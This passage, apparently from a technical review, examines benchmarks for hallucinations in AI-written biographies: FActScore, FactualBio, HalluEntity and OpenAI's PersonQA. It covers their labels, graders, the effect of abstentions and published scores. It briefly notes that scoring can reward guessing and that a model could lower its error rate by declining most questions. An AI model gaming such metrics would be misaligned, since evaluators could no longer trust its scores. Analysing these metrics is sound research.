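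Conflicts within Wikipedia are rarer. In one case, Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the start of Tim Fischer's term as an ambassador. People who share a name cause a related problem, which *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) illustrates with two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. If a biography mixes facts about both, Wikipedia can support each fact even though no such person exists. The problem is worst when the grader can search all of Wikipedia or the web, because a grader that consulted only the footballer's page would reject facts about the swimmer.

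Even if all three assumptions held, a fact labeled "not supported" would not necessarily be false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were unsupported because Wikipedia did not mention something it would be expected to include, such as an actor's role in a film. Five were subjective statements and three were annotators' mistakes. In a separate sample of 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT wrote about little-known people, other websites confirmed three.

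### What the human labels showed

The human-graded scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. These scores for early 2023 systems are now of historical interest, but the published share of facts given each label still shows how much the scoring rules affect the results.

| System | Supported (%) | Not supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Abstentions (%) | FActScore (%) | Score without irrelevant facts (%) |
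|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 | 85.4 |

ChatGPT's score follows from its first three shares:

$$\frac{50.0}{50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3} = 58.3\%$$

Irrelevant facts are in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. The annotators' instructions treated them differently, as material to delete without checking. Leaving them out gives

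$$\frac{50.0}{50.0 + 27.5} = 64.5\%$$

This figure and the others in the table's last column are approximate, because exact ones would require recalculating every biography separately. PerplexityAI gains the most from the change, and its lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 to 21 points. It often copied search results that had little to do with the person. About a quarter of its biographies contained sentences unrelated to the prompt, compared with about 1% for the other two systems.

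Neither calculation includes the 14.2% of prompts that ChatGPT declined to answer. If abstentions counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0% and its lead over InstructGPT would shrink from 16 points to 8. That would be harsh, since declining to answer is better than inventing a biography, but leaving abstentions out helps a model that declines the hardest names. If ChatGPT had answered those 26 prompts with a precision of 16%, its result for the least-known people, its overall score would have been about 52%.

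Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. InstructGPT averaged 26 facts per biography, ChatGPT 35 and PerplexityAI 41.

### Rare people and late facts

ChatGPT's factual precision dropped from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least known. The exact percentages are uncertain because each level of fame included only about 37 people, and fewer after abstentions. The trend is clearer, because all three systems were less precise about less famous people.

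PerplexityAI's precision in biographies fell by half in relative terms from common to rare subjects. This drop was less expected, because earlier studies of short factual questions had found that models with access to a search engine or document collection did about as well on rare subjects as on common ones. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences had one, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported sentences.

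In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that early facts such as nationality are more common in training text and that one error leads to others, but they did not test these explanations. The pattern means that a test with one-line answers can miss errors that appear only in longer text.

### The automatic grader

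At $4 per biography, human grading is too expensive to repeat for every new model. Min and colleagues therefore built a program that estimates the score in three steps:

1. InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic facts, with no human revision.
2. A search model picks the five passages most relevant to the fact from the person's Wikipedia page, in a copy of Wikipedia dated April 1, 2023.
3. A language model reads the passages and the fact, and judges whether the fact is true or false.

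The program's evidence is narrower than the annotators', who could read whole pages and follow links to others.

Min and colleagues compared several variants of the third step. The simplest gives the grader no passages, so it judges from memory. Another replaces the true-or-false question with a masking check, which hides each token of the fact in turn and uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely that token is. A combined variant accepts a fact only if it passes both the true-or-false question and the masking check. The combination helps when a grader relies on stereotypes. A LLaMA grader answered "true" to the false statement that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even when given passages, which Min and colleagues attribute to his name. The masking check rejected the statement because a passage describes him as a Canadian architect.

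The table compares the human scores with the estimates from four variants. ChatGPT is both a grader and one of the systems being tested. The LLaMA grader is a small open model trained to follow instructions.

| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
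| LLaMA with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA with passages and masking check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

ChatGPT accepted 90% of the facts in its own biographies when it judged them from memory, including many that the annotators had rejected. Its estimates came much closer to the human scores when it had passages to consult.

The paper's abstract reports an error under 2% for the automatic grader, meaning that its score differs from the human score by less than two percentage points. No single variant achieved this for all three systems. The LLaMA grader with the masking check was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. The ChatGPT grader with passages was within 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but 5.1 and 6.8 points too high for the other two. Getting under 2% therefore requires choosing the best grader for each system, which someone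 testing a new model can't do without human labels. Min and colleagues advise running both graders and reporting how well they correlate.

### How a small average error hides wrong labels

A grader's estimate of factual precision is close to correct if its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. For example, if it wrongly accepts 12 facts out of 100 and wrongly rejects 12 others, its estimate is exactly right although 24 of its labels are wrong.

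The LLaMA grader with the masking check came close to this on ChatGPT's biographies. Min and colleagues also used F1 to measure how well each grader finds individual unsupported facts. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect grader gets 100. The LLaMA grader scored 70.5 and ChatGPT with passages scored 80.2. Together with the estimates in the previous table, these scores give an approximate count of wrong labels per 100 facts. The annotators did not count about 42 of those 100 facts as supported.

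| Per 100 facts in ChatGPT's biographies | LLaMA with masking check | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the grader rejected | 41 | 35 |
| Correctly rejected | 29 | 31 |
| Wrongly rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrongly accepted | 12 | 11 |
| Wrong labels in total | 24 | 15 |
| Error of the average, in points | 0.4 | 6.8 |

The counts are approximate because the F1 scores use facts that people had revised, while the estimates use the automatic split. Even so, the grader with the more accurate average made considerably more mistakes. ChatGPT made fewer mistakes, but most were in the same direction, so they did not cancel out in its average.

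Min and colleagues examined 30 of the mistakes ChatGPT made as a grader. In 70% of them, the five passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. For example, a grader often needs the whole page to establish that an actor was not in a film. In another 17%, ChatGPT gave the wrong label because of an unrelated passage, and gave the correct one when provided with only the relevant passage.

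These mistakes matter most to researchers who treat the labels as correct when they test error detectors. *IUQ* (2026) tests a way of estimating a model's uncertainty about single claims, using labels from GPT-4o and Wikipedia, so each wrong label raises or lowers the method's score. *AGSC* (2026) compares its uncertainty estimates with the FActScore of whole biographies. Some mistakes cancel out within a biography, but less reliably than in an average over hundreds of people.

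Newer graders also make mistakes. For *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people from FActScore's list, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared them with up to 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article. Sonnet 5 labelled 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted. A manual check changed 15 of these labels to "supported" or "insufficient". The check covered only these 20 claims, so the error rate of the other 80 labels is unknown.

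### Twelve models and human-written biographies

Min and colleagues used their program to grade 6,500 biographies of 500 people, none of whom were among the first 183. Human grading would have cost $26,000. The biographies came from 12 models and from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. The abstract's count of 13 models includes the human-written DBpedia set.

Min and colleagues published these scores with the program. Grader A is ChatGPT with passages, and grader B is LLaMA with passages and the masking check.

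| Model | Grader A | Grader B | Answered (%) | Facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 88.2 | 60.8 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 37.0 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 100.0 | 17.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 99.8 | 27.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 100.0 | 16.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.6 | 40.7 | 76.6 | 50.9 |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.7 | 36.5 | 100.0 | 17.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 91.0 | 45.6 |
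| MPT Chat 7B | 30.1 | 27.9 | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Oasst Pythia 12B | 25.1 | 20.8 | 100.0 | 39.7 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.7 | 17.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 |
| StableLM tuned 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 66.6 | 38.0 |

The human-written biographies scored well above all 12 models. Within the Alpaca and Vicuna families, larger models were more accurate. But accuracy also varied among models of the same size. The 7-billion-parameter models scored from about 17% to 40% with grader A.

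The two graders' scores rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.99, but they are not equal. Grader A's score was 13 points higher than grader B's for GPT-4, but only one point higher for StableLM. The graders also disagree about three close pairs: GPT-4 and ChatGPT, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, and Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. A 20-point gap between two models is therefore convincing, but a gap of one or two points may depend on the grader.

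GPT-4 and ChatGPT had nearly the same precision, but GPT-4 declined fewer prompts and wrote 61 facts per answer, compared with 37 for ChatGPT.

The program costs about $1 per 100 sentences, or 8 cents for a typical ChatGPT biography. By default, it does not detect abstentions, so it may grade a reply that declines to answer as if it were a biography. Users can turn detection on or mark abstentions beforehand. The program also lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten facts unless the user turns this penalty off.

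### The names in 2026 research

Researchers in 2026 still use the FActScore names, but often with other prompts and graders. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a small Mistral model to write biographies at a requested level of accuracy. *KARLA* (2026) tests models that retrieve facts from a knowledge base. Amatya and colleagues used the names to compare five training methods for factual accuracy. Before filtering out irrelevant claims, they found no significant gain in biographies over the untrained model. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a "FActScore" for models trained on synthetic text, but does not use Min and colleagues' people as topics.

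| Work | Subjects | Prompt | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 500 people for training and development, 183 for the test | Original, plus a requested confidence level | FActScore with Wikipedia |
| Amatya and colleagues | 495 people | Original | VeriScore, a newer program that uses web search |
| *KARLA* | First 100 people | Original, followed by the name and "is" | Official program with ChatGPT |
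| *IUQ* | 50 people chosen at random | Original | GPT-4o with Wikipedia |
| *It's All Training* | 500 topics from other Wikipedia articles | "What do you know about" and the topic | DeepSeek-V3 with the topic's article |

Each change can affect the score. The prompt in *KARLA* contains the first words of the biography, which probably makes a model less likely to decline. *KARLA* also limits answers to 256 tokens, which may raise precision by cutting off later facts. Scores vary more with smaller samples. Min and colleagues found this when they drew random subsets of 40, 100 and 200 people from their 500, although the order of the models mostly stayed the same.

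Companies also reuse the names. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test that uses the FActScore prompts, and the model o3 checks the claims by browsing the web.

Gong and colleagues kept the two lists apart, so they did not train and test on the same people. Both lists have been public since 2023, so other developers may have trained and tested on the same people. A model trained on the lists could score higher on these 683 people than on others who are equally well known.

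## FactualBio and HalluEntity: labels on single claims and phrases

FactualBio and HalluEntity are benchmarks for hallucination detectors, with labels on smaller units than the sentences in WikiBio GPT-3. FactualBio has labels for 150 single claims from biographies written by GPT-4. HalluEntity has labels for 18,785 words and short phrases in the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore. Labels on smaller units show which part of a sentence is wrong, but they can hide errors in how correct parts are combined.

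### The 21 biographies in FactualBio

Farquhar and colleagues built FactualBio for their 2024 paper in *Nature*. They chose 21 people from WikiBio who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online, and had GPT-4 write a paragraph of about 440 characters on each. GPT-4 then split each paragraph into claims, and the researchers labelled all 150 claims true or false by hand, finding 45 false. They agreed with how GPT-4 had split every paragraph, whereas FActScore's annotators had often revised the claims InstructGPT produced.

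Farquhar and colleagues look for confabulations, a subset of hallucinations in which the answer is both wrong and arbitrary, so it changes when the model is asked again. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. The paper's method, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning.

To apply this to a biography, Farquhar and colleagues ask the model questions, which fix the subject of the answer. They found that regenerating each sentence several times from the text before it fails, because the subject can change. After "Ilse Varnholt is a Danish marine biologist", one version may continue with her childhood, another with her research and a third with her family. These sentences differ in meaning, so the model looks uncertain even if it can reliably state all three facts and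 only varies in which one it mentions next.

### Semantic entropy for one claim

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into claims.
2. It writes six questions that each claim could answer, without using the claim's specific facts in the questions.
3. GPT-4 answers every question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. DeBERTa, a smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies another, groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning.
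5. The entropy of the groups gives a score for each question, and the average over the six questions is the claim's score.

With $p_c$ for the share of the four statements that fall in group $c$, the entropy for one question is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

It is 0 if all four statements agree and 1.39 if all four differ. The table shows an example for the claim that Varnholt grew up in Aarhus, using invented questions and answers.

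| Question | New answers | Group sizes, with the claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which town did she grow up? | Aarhus, Odense, Aalborg | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| Where did she live as a child? | Odense, Odense, Aarhus | 2, 2 | 0.69 |
| Where did she go to school? | Odense, Aalborg, Copenhagen | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |
| Which town does she come from? | Aarhus, Aarhus, Odense | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| In which country did she grow up? | Denmark, Denmark, Denmark | 4 | 0 |
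| In which part of Europe did she grow up? | Scandinavia, Scandinavia, Scandinavia | 4 | 0 |

The average is 0.61. The last two questions lower it from 0.92, because each has the same answer whichever Danish town she grew up in. Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions is the main source of errors in the procedure.

Grouping can also go wrong. For short factual questions, the researchers put two answers together only if each implied the other. This rule separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" as the launch date of a television service, so the model looked uncertain even though both answers were right. For biographies they used a looser rule, under which one answer has to imply the other and neither may contradict the other, so "Denmark" can be grouped with the claim about Aarhus in the table. But "Denmark" is also compatible with Odense, so a vague answer can hide a disagreement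 between two towns.

GPT-4 often declined to answer the questions. If more than half of the answers contain wording such as "unknown" or "not available", the method assigns the maximum entropy. A true claim can therefore look highly suspect because GPT-4 declined to answer.

### How well it worked, and on how much evidence

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with two simpler methods. In the first, they showed GPT-4 the claim and asked whether it was likely to be true. In the second, a version of P(True), they also showed GPT-4 the newly sampled answers, asked the question ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the confidence score. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both.

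They also measured the accuracy of the claims left after a detector removes the most suspect ones. In FactualBio, 70% of the claims are true at the start, and a perfect detector would raise this to 87.5% by removing a fifth of all claims. Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy until a fifth of the claims had been removed, after which P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy.

FactualBio is too small to separate detectors with similar scores. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.75, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.66 to 0.84 if the 150 claims were independent. The true interval is probably wider, because there are about seven claims per person, and those are likely to be right or wrong together. All of the text also comes from one version of GPT-4.

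Stronger evidence for semantic entropy comes from the paper's larger tests, in which six open models answered questions from five datasets. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that treats different wordings as different answers. But those tests used single-sentence answers, and *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) cites evidence that methods for short answers generalize poorly to long text.

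Like SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues attribute such errors to causes such as misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning, and want researchers to treat them separately from confabulations. But FactualBio's labels do not distinguish the two. The 45 false claims may include consistent errors, so the results probably understate how well the method finds confabulations. Someone checking whether a biography is true would still count those errors as misses.

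### From facts to phrases in HalluEntity

Some detectors score every word of a text, so testing them requires labels on the words themselves. FActScore labels atomic facts, which are written out separately from the text. Yeh and colleagues therefore mapped those labels back onto the 157 ChatGPT biographies that were not refusals. They call the labelled units entities, but these include ordinary words such as "is" and even commas.

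Suppose a biography says that a man "was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia". FActScore has one fact for the date, labelled true, and one for the place, labelled false. Both facts contain the words "He was born", so the labels apply only to the parts that differ, the date and "Ramos Mejia". Shared and neutral words count as true. If no other fact has a similar structure, the label applies to the most informative phrase and the remaining words count as true. GPT-4o applied these rules, guided by two examples labelled by hand by Yeh and colleagues, who then checked and corrected its output.

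One of the two examples is a short biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew. Four of its eight facts are false, but only four of its 28 phrases are false, because words such as "and" and "in" count as true phrases. The same effect explains why only 15% of the phrases in HalluEntity are false, while FActScore's annotators found no support for about 42% of the facts in the same biographies.

The mapping can go wrong when an error lies in the connection between two phrases. If the text says Varnholt took her doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, but she taught there and took her doctorate elsewhere, GPT-4o could mark either "doctorate" or "University of Copenhagen" as false. A detector that flagged the other phrase would then be scored as having one missed error and one false alarm, even though it found the problem.

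Other mistakes come from FActScore. Yeh and colleagues merged "irrelevant" with "not supported", so a phrase from a true but irrelevant statement about a television show is labelled false. Gaps in Wikipedia also cause wrong labels. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, describes cases where GPT-4o marked a phrase as true although FActScore had found no support for the fact. The researchers checked these cases with Google and corrected the label where necessary, but a true fact missing from Wikipedia kept its false label if GPT-4o followed FActScore.

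### Where the false phrases are

The share of false words rises from 9% among the first six words of a sentence to 25% in the middle and 36% among the last six. Part of this rise probably comes from grammar and the labelling rules, because a biography sentence usually opens with a name or pronoun, which the rules mark as true, and often ends with a date or place. The rise is therefore weak evidence that a model becomes less accurate as it writes a sentence.

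Dates and most other kinds of named entities are also wrong more often than other words, with error rates often above 30%, compared with 18.2%. People's names are an exception at 13.4%, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to the prompt supplying the subject's name.

The HalluEntity paper compares five formulas that turn a model's word probabilities into a suspicion score. The table gives the results with Llama 3 8B computing the probabilities. Random guessing would score 0.50 in the first column of numbers and 0.15 in the second.

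| Formula | What raises a word's score | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The word is improbable | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Entropy | Many different words are plausible at that point | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| CCP | Likely alternatives contradict the word | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| SAR | The word is improbable and matters to the sentence's meaning | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Focus | The word is a keyword that is improbable or follows suspect words | 0.78 | 0.40 |

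Focus did best with all 17 models that Yeh and colleagues tried, and model size made little difference. CCP had its best balance of precision and recall when it flagged every phrase in the dataset.

Some of Focus's lead comes from ignoring words such as "is" and "to", which the labels nearly always mark as true. In the McAndrew example, a rule that flags every name, noun, date and nationality would get an AUROC of 0.88 without using any information about her. Yeh and colleagues prefer the precision-recall measure partly for this reason. They also found that Focus often flags correct names, such as the film *A Bronx Tale* in a biography of the actress Taral Hicks. ChatGPT could have listed her films in any order, so each correct title was fairly improbable. Regenerated sentences cause the same problem in FactualBio, where uncertainty about what to mention next looks like uncertainty about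 the facts.

The low scores are for word probabilities from models that did not write the biographies, so ChatGPT's own probabilities might do better.

### Phrase labels from a model with web search

For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted far more labelled text than HalluEntity offers. They had Claude Sonnet 4 read answers from five open models, pick out names, dates, citations and similar phrases, and search the web for evidence on each. Claude labelled each phrase as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. They discarded any phrase that did not appear word for word in the answer, because Claude sometimes invented phrases.

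Only 500 of the about 22,000 prompts in the new set, LongFact++, ask for biographies of people on FActScore's lists. The rest concern specialist topics, research literature and court cases. The test set has a larger share of biographies, about 250 of 2,000 prompts, but the published scores for LongFact++ combine them with medical, legal and citation prompts.

A human annotator, working independently with web search, agreed with Claude's label on 84% of 50 phrases. With so few phrases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. This check also could not reveal errors in phrases that Claude had never picked out, so Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude picked out 729 of the altered phrases (80.6%) and labeled them all correctly, but it never selected the other 175 for checking.

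Claude also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the phrases it checked in unaltered text. At these rates, if one phrase in five were false, about 44% of the phrases labelled as hallucinated would be true. The problem may be worse for little-known people, because a phrase counts as hallucinated when Claude finds too little information about it.

Obeso and colleagues used the labels to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations as it writes. On LongFact++, their best probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy. The comparison favors the probe in two ways. Claude labelled both the training and test data, so a probe can score higher by learning Claude's labelling patterns, including its mistakes. The scores hardly changed when Claude Opus 4 labelled some of the test answers instead, but a related model may share those patterns. The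 semantic entropy baseline also differs from the method used on FactualBio. It cuts the text just before a phrase and samples ten continuations, which can differ simply because the model moves on to another fact.

Probes take much less compute than repeated sampling. On FactualBio, semantic entropy needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole dataset. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues report that probes using only one sample can match methods that use many.

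### What sentence, claim and phrase labels miss

The McAndrew example has two sentences, and all of its errors are in the first.

| Unit | False units in the example | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 of 2 | Which part is wrong, and how much of it |
| Claim | 4 of 8 | Where the error is in the text, and whether the claims belong together |
| Phrase | 4 of 28 | False connections between real people, places and dates |

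Sentence labels lose the most detail. WikiBio GPT-3 has separate labels for minor and major inaccuracies, but later users often merge the two, as *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) does. A sentence with one wrong date then counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

Claim labels show how much of a sentence is wrong, but each label applies to a claim in isolation. Amatya and colleagues give examples of repeated claims that an automatic grader counted as supported each time. A more serious problem is a biography that combines true claims about different people, as with the two Dick Hanleys. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* tests this with 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 entries.

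Phrase labels show a reader which words to doubt, but they work poorly when the error is a false connection between real people or things. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, Claude picked out a phrase stating that the U.S. Senate never ratified an agreement because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The Senate and Jackson are both real, so if the statement is false, neither name is the error. Claude handled such cases by labelling a whole clause, which is close to labelling a claim.

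Researchers can turn phrase or claim labels into sentence labels by counting a sentence as false if any part of it is false. Deriving finer labels from coarser ones requires new judgements about where each error lies, so Yeh and colleagues needed GPT-4o and manual checks even though FActScore had already labelled the facts.

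## PersonQA: a private test reported in OpenAI's system cards

PersonQA is a private set of questions about people that OpenAI uses to measure how often its models hallucinate. OpenAI reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about the safety of new models. Outsiders have only the scores and a few sentences of description, so they can't check the test itself for mistakes, as they can with the biographies and labels in WikiBio GPT-3 or HalluEntity.

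PersonQA consists of questions about people rather than requests for biographies. If the question is where Ilse Varnholt grew up, a model can name a town or reply that it doesn't know, but it can't switch to a fact it is more likely to get right. The test set already contains the expected answer, so nobody has to split the reply into atomic facts.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024) describes PersonQA as a dataset of questions and "publicly available facts about people". The facts fall into 18 categories, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which gives the children of a well-known person as its one example.

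OpenAI reports accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly, and a hallucination rate. The o1 card defines the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines it as how often the model answers incorrectly, so even an answer that was right until recently counts as a hallucination.

None of these cards gives the names, the number of questions, the prompts, the sampling settings or the grader. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI did not seem to have shared further details.

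OpenAI has disclosed far more about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on many subjects, than about PersonQA. Its system cards often include both. The comparison below uses OpenAI's description of SimpleQA in *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024).

| | SimpleQA | PersonQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,326, all public | Private, number undisclosed |
| Answer key | Two people had to reach the same answer independently | "Publicly available facts", source undisclosed |
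| Answers that change over time | Excluded | At least some included |
| Grader | ChatGPT, which marks replies correct, incorrect or not attempted | Undisclosed |
| Estimated share of faulty questions | About 3% | Undisclosed |

The 3% estimate comes from a third person, who answered 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and disagreed with the answer key on 5.6% of them. OpenAI traced half of these disagreements to real faults, such as ambiguous questions or websites that contradict each other.

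### The published results

The best-known PersonQA results date from April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini. In the system card for those models, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% and an accuracy of 59%, while o4-mini had a hallucination rate of 48% and an accuracy of 36%. The card also lists o1, with a hallucination rate of 16% and an accuracy of 47%. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had reported a hallucination rate of 19% and an accuracy of 78% in the card for GPT-4.5.

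The PersonQA scores in OpenAI's April card appear to be shares of all questions, including those the model did not answer. The two scores for o1 add up to only 63%, and the remaining 37% appear to be abstentions. OpenAI calls PersonQA a measure of "accuracy on attempted answers", which suggests that unanswered questions do not count, but in that case the two scores would add up to 100%, since an answer is either right or wrong. OpenAI describes SimpleQA in the same words, and its *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides the scores on that test into correct answers, errors and abstentions that total 100%.

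The table applies this reading to PersonQA. It also includes o3-mini, which OpenAI (2025) tested in January 2025, and gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models with downloadable weights that OpenAI tested that August. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Card | Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Unanswered (%) | Wrong among answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | GPT-4o | 50 | 30 | 20 | 38 |
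| December 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 52 | 20 | 65 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 55 | 20 | 25 | 27 |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 21.7 | 14.8 | 63.5 | 41 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 78 | 19 | 3 | 20 |
| April 2025 | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |
| August 2025 | o4-mini | 35.6 | 36.1 | 28.3 | 50 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8 | 49.1 | 21.1 | 62 |
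| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 53.2 | 31.3 | 77 |

o3-mini has the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it left almost two in three questions unanswered. Of the answers it did give, 41% were wrong. GPT-4.5 has a higher hallucination rate, but it answered nearly every question and only 20% of its answers were wrong.

Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1. This is correct as a share of all questions (33% against 16%), but as a share of the questions each model answered, o3's rate was about 1.4 times o1's (36% against 25%).

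### How abstentions enter a rate

Let $C$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly, $W$ the share it gets wrong and $A$ the share it declines, so that $C + W + A = 1$. The two error rates are

$$\text{errors per question} = W \qquad\qquad \text{errors per attempted answer} = \frac{W}{C + W}$$

OpenAI's SimpleQA example shows how far they can diverge. It compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 series released in August 2025. SimpleQA's questions are not limited to people.

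| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (errors per question) | 26% | 75% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 54% | 76% |

The newer model makes 65% fewer errors per question, mainly because it gives no answer much more often. It makes only 28% fewer errors per attempted answer, and those answers are still wrong more often than right.

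gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 51 more questions per 100 than o4-mini did, but it made 49 fewer errors and gave only two fewer correct answers. o4-mini still scores higher on accuracy alone, by 24% to 22%.

OpenAI argues that such scoring encourages models to guess. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" never earns one. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They propose penalizing confident errors more than abstentions. In the SimpleQA example, deducting a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the ranking, giving gpt-5-thinking-mini 20.7 and o4-mini 20.25.

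A model can get zero errors per question by declining every question, or zero errors per attempted answer by answering only the easiest one. FActScore has a weakness similar to the second. If a benchmark publishes the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined, readers can calculate either rate.

The shares also depend on what the grader accepts as an abstention. SimpleQA counts a false statement as incorrect even if it is hedged. One of its questions asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a reply that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", is graded incorrect. OpenAI has not disclosed PersonQA's rule, so it is unclear whether "possibly Aarhus, but I'm not certain" would count as a wrong answer about Varnholt's childhood or as an abstention.

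### Does o3 only make more claims?

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 and o3, because smaller models know less about the world. To explain the gap between o1 and o3, OpenAI writes that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more right claims and more wrong ones, but adds that the cause needs more research.

The April scores are consistent with this account, but they are limited evidence for it. Per 100 questions, o1 answered 63 and o3 answered 92, a net increase of 12 correct answers and 17 errors.

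If o3 had answered those 92 questions with o1's error rate per attempted answer, its hallucination rate would have been about 23%, which leaves the other 10 points unexplained. The questions o1 declined may have been harder, so o3 made most of its additional errors on them. Or o3 may also be less reliable on questions that o1 could answer. The published totals are compatible with both explanations, as these invented breakdowns show.

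| o3's results per 100 questions | Of the 63 that o1 answered | Of the 37 that o1 declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If o3 only answers more | 47 right, 16 wrong | 12 right, 17 wrong, 8 declined | 59 right, 33 wrong |
| If o3 is also less reliable | 40 right, 23 wrong | 19 right, 10 wrong, 8 declined | 59 right, 33 wrong |

The error rate of o3 on the questions o1 answered would distinguish between them. OpenAI could calculate it from the graded answers and publish it without revealing any questions. It could also instruct both models to answer every question, which would remove the difference in abstentions.

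A third useful figure would be the number of claims per answer, because "more claims" could also mean longer answers. On SimpleQA, the answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect although it contains the right name. If PersonQA has the same rule, a model can turn a correct answer into an error by adding details.

Other results suggest that willingness to answer is only part of the cause. GPT-4.5 answered 97% of the questions, more than o3, but got 19% wrong, compared with 33% for o3. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its most knowledgeable model at the time, and a model that knows more can answer more questions without making more errors. On SimpleQA, o1 already answered 91% of the questions, so o3 had less room to answer more. o3 answered all of them, and per 100 questions it gave two more correct answers and seven more wrong ones than o1.

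### Scores that change between cards

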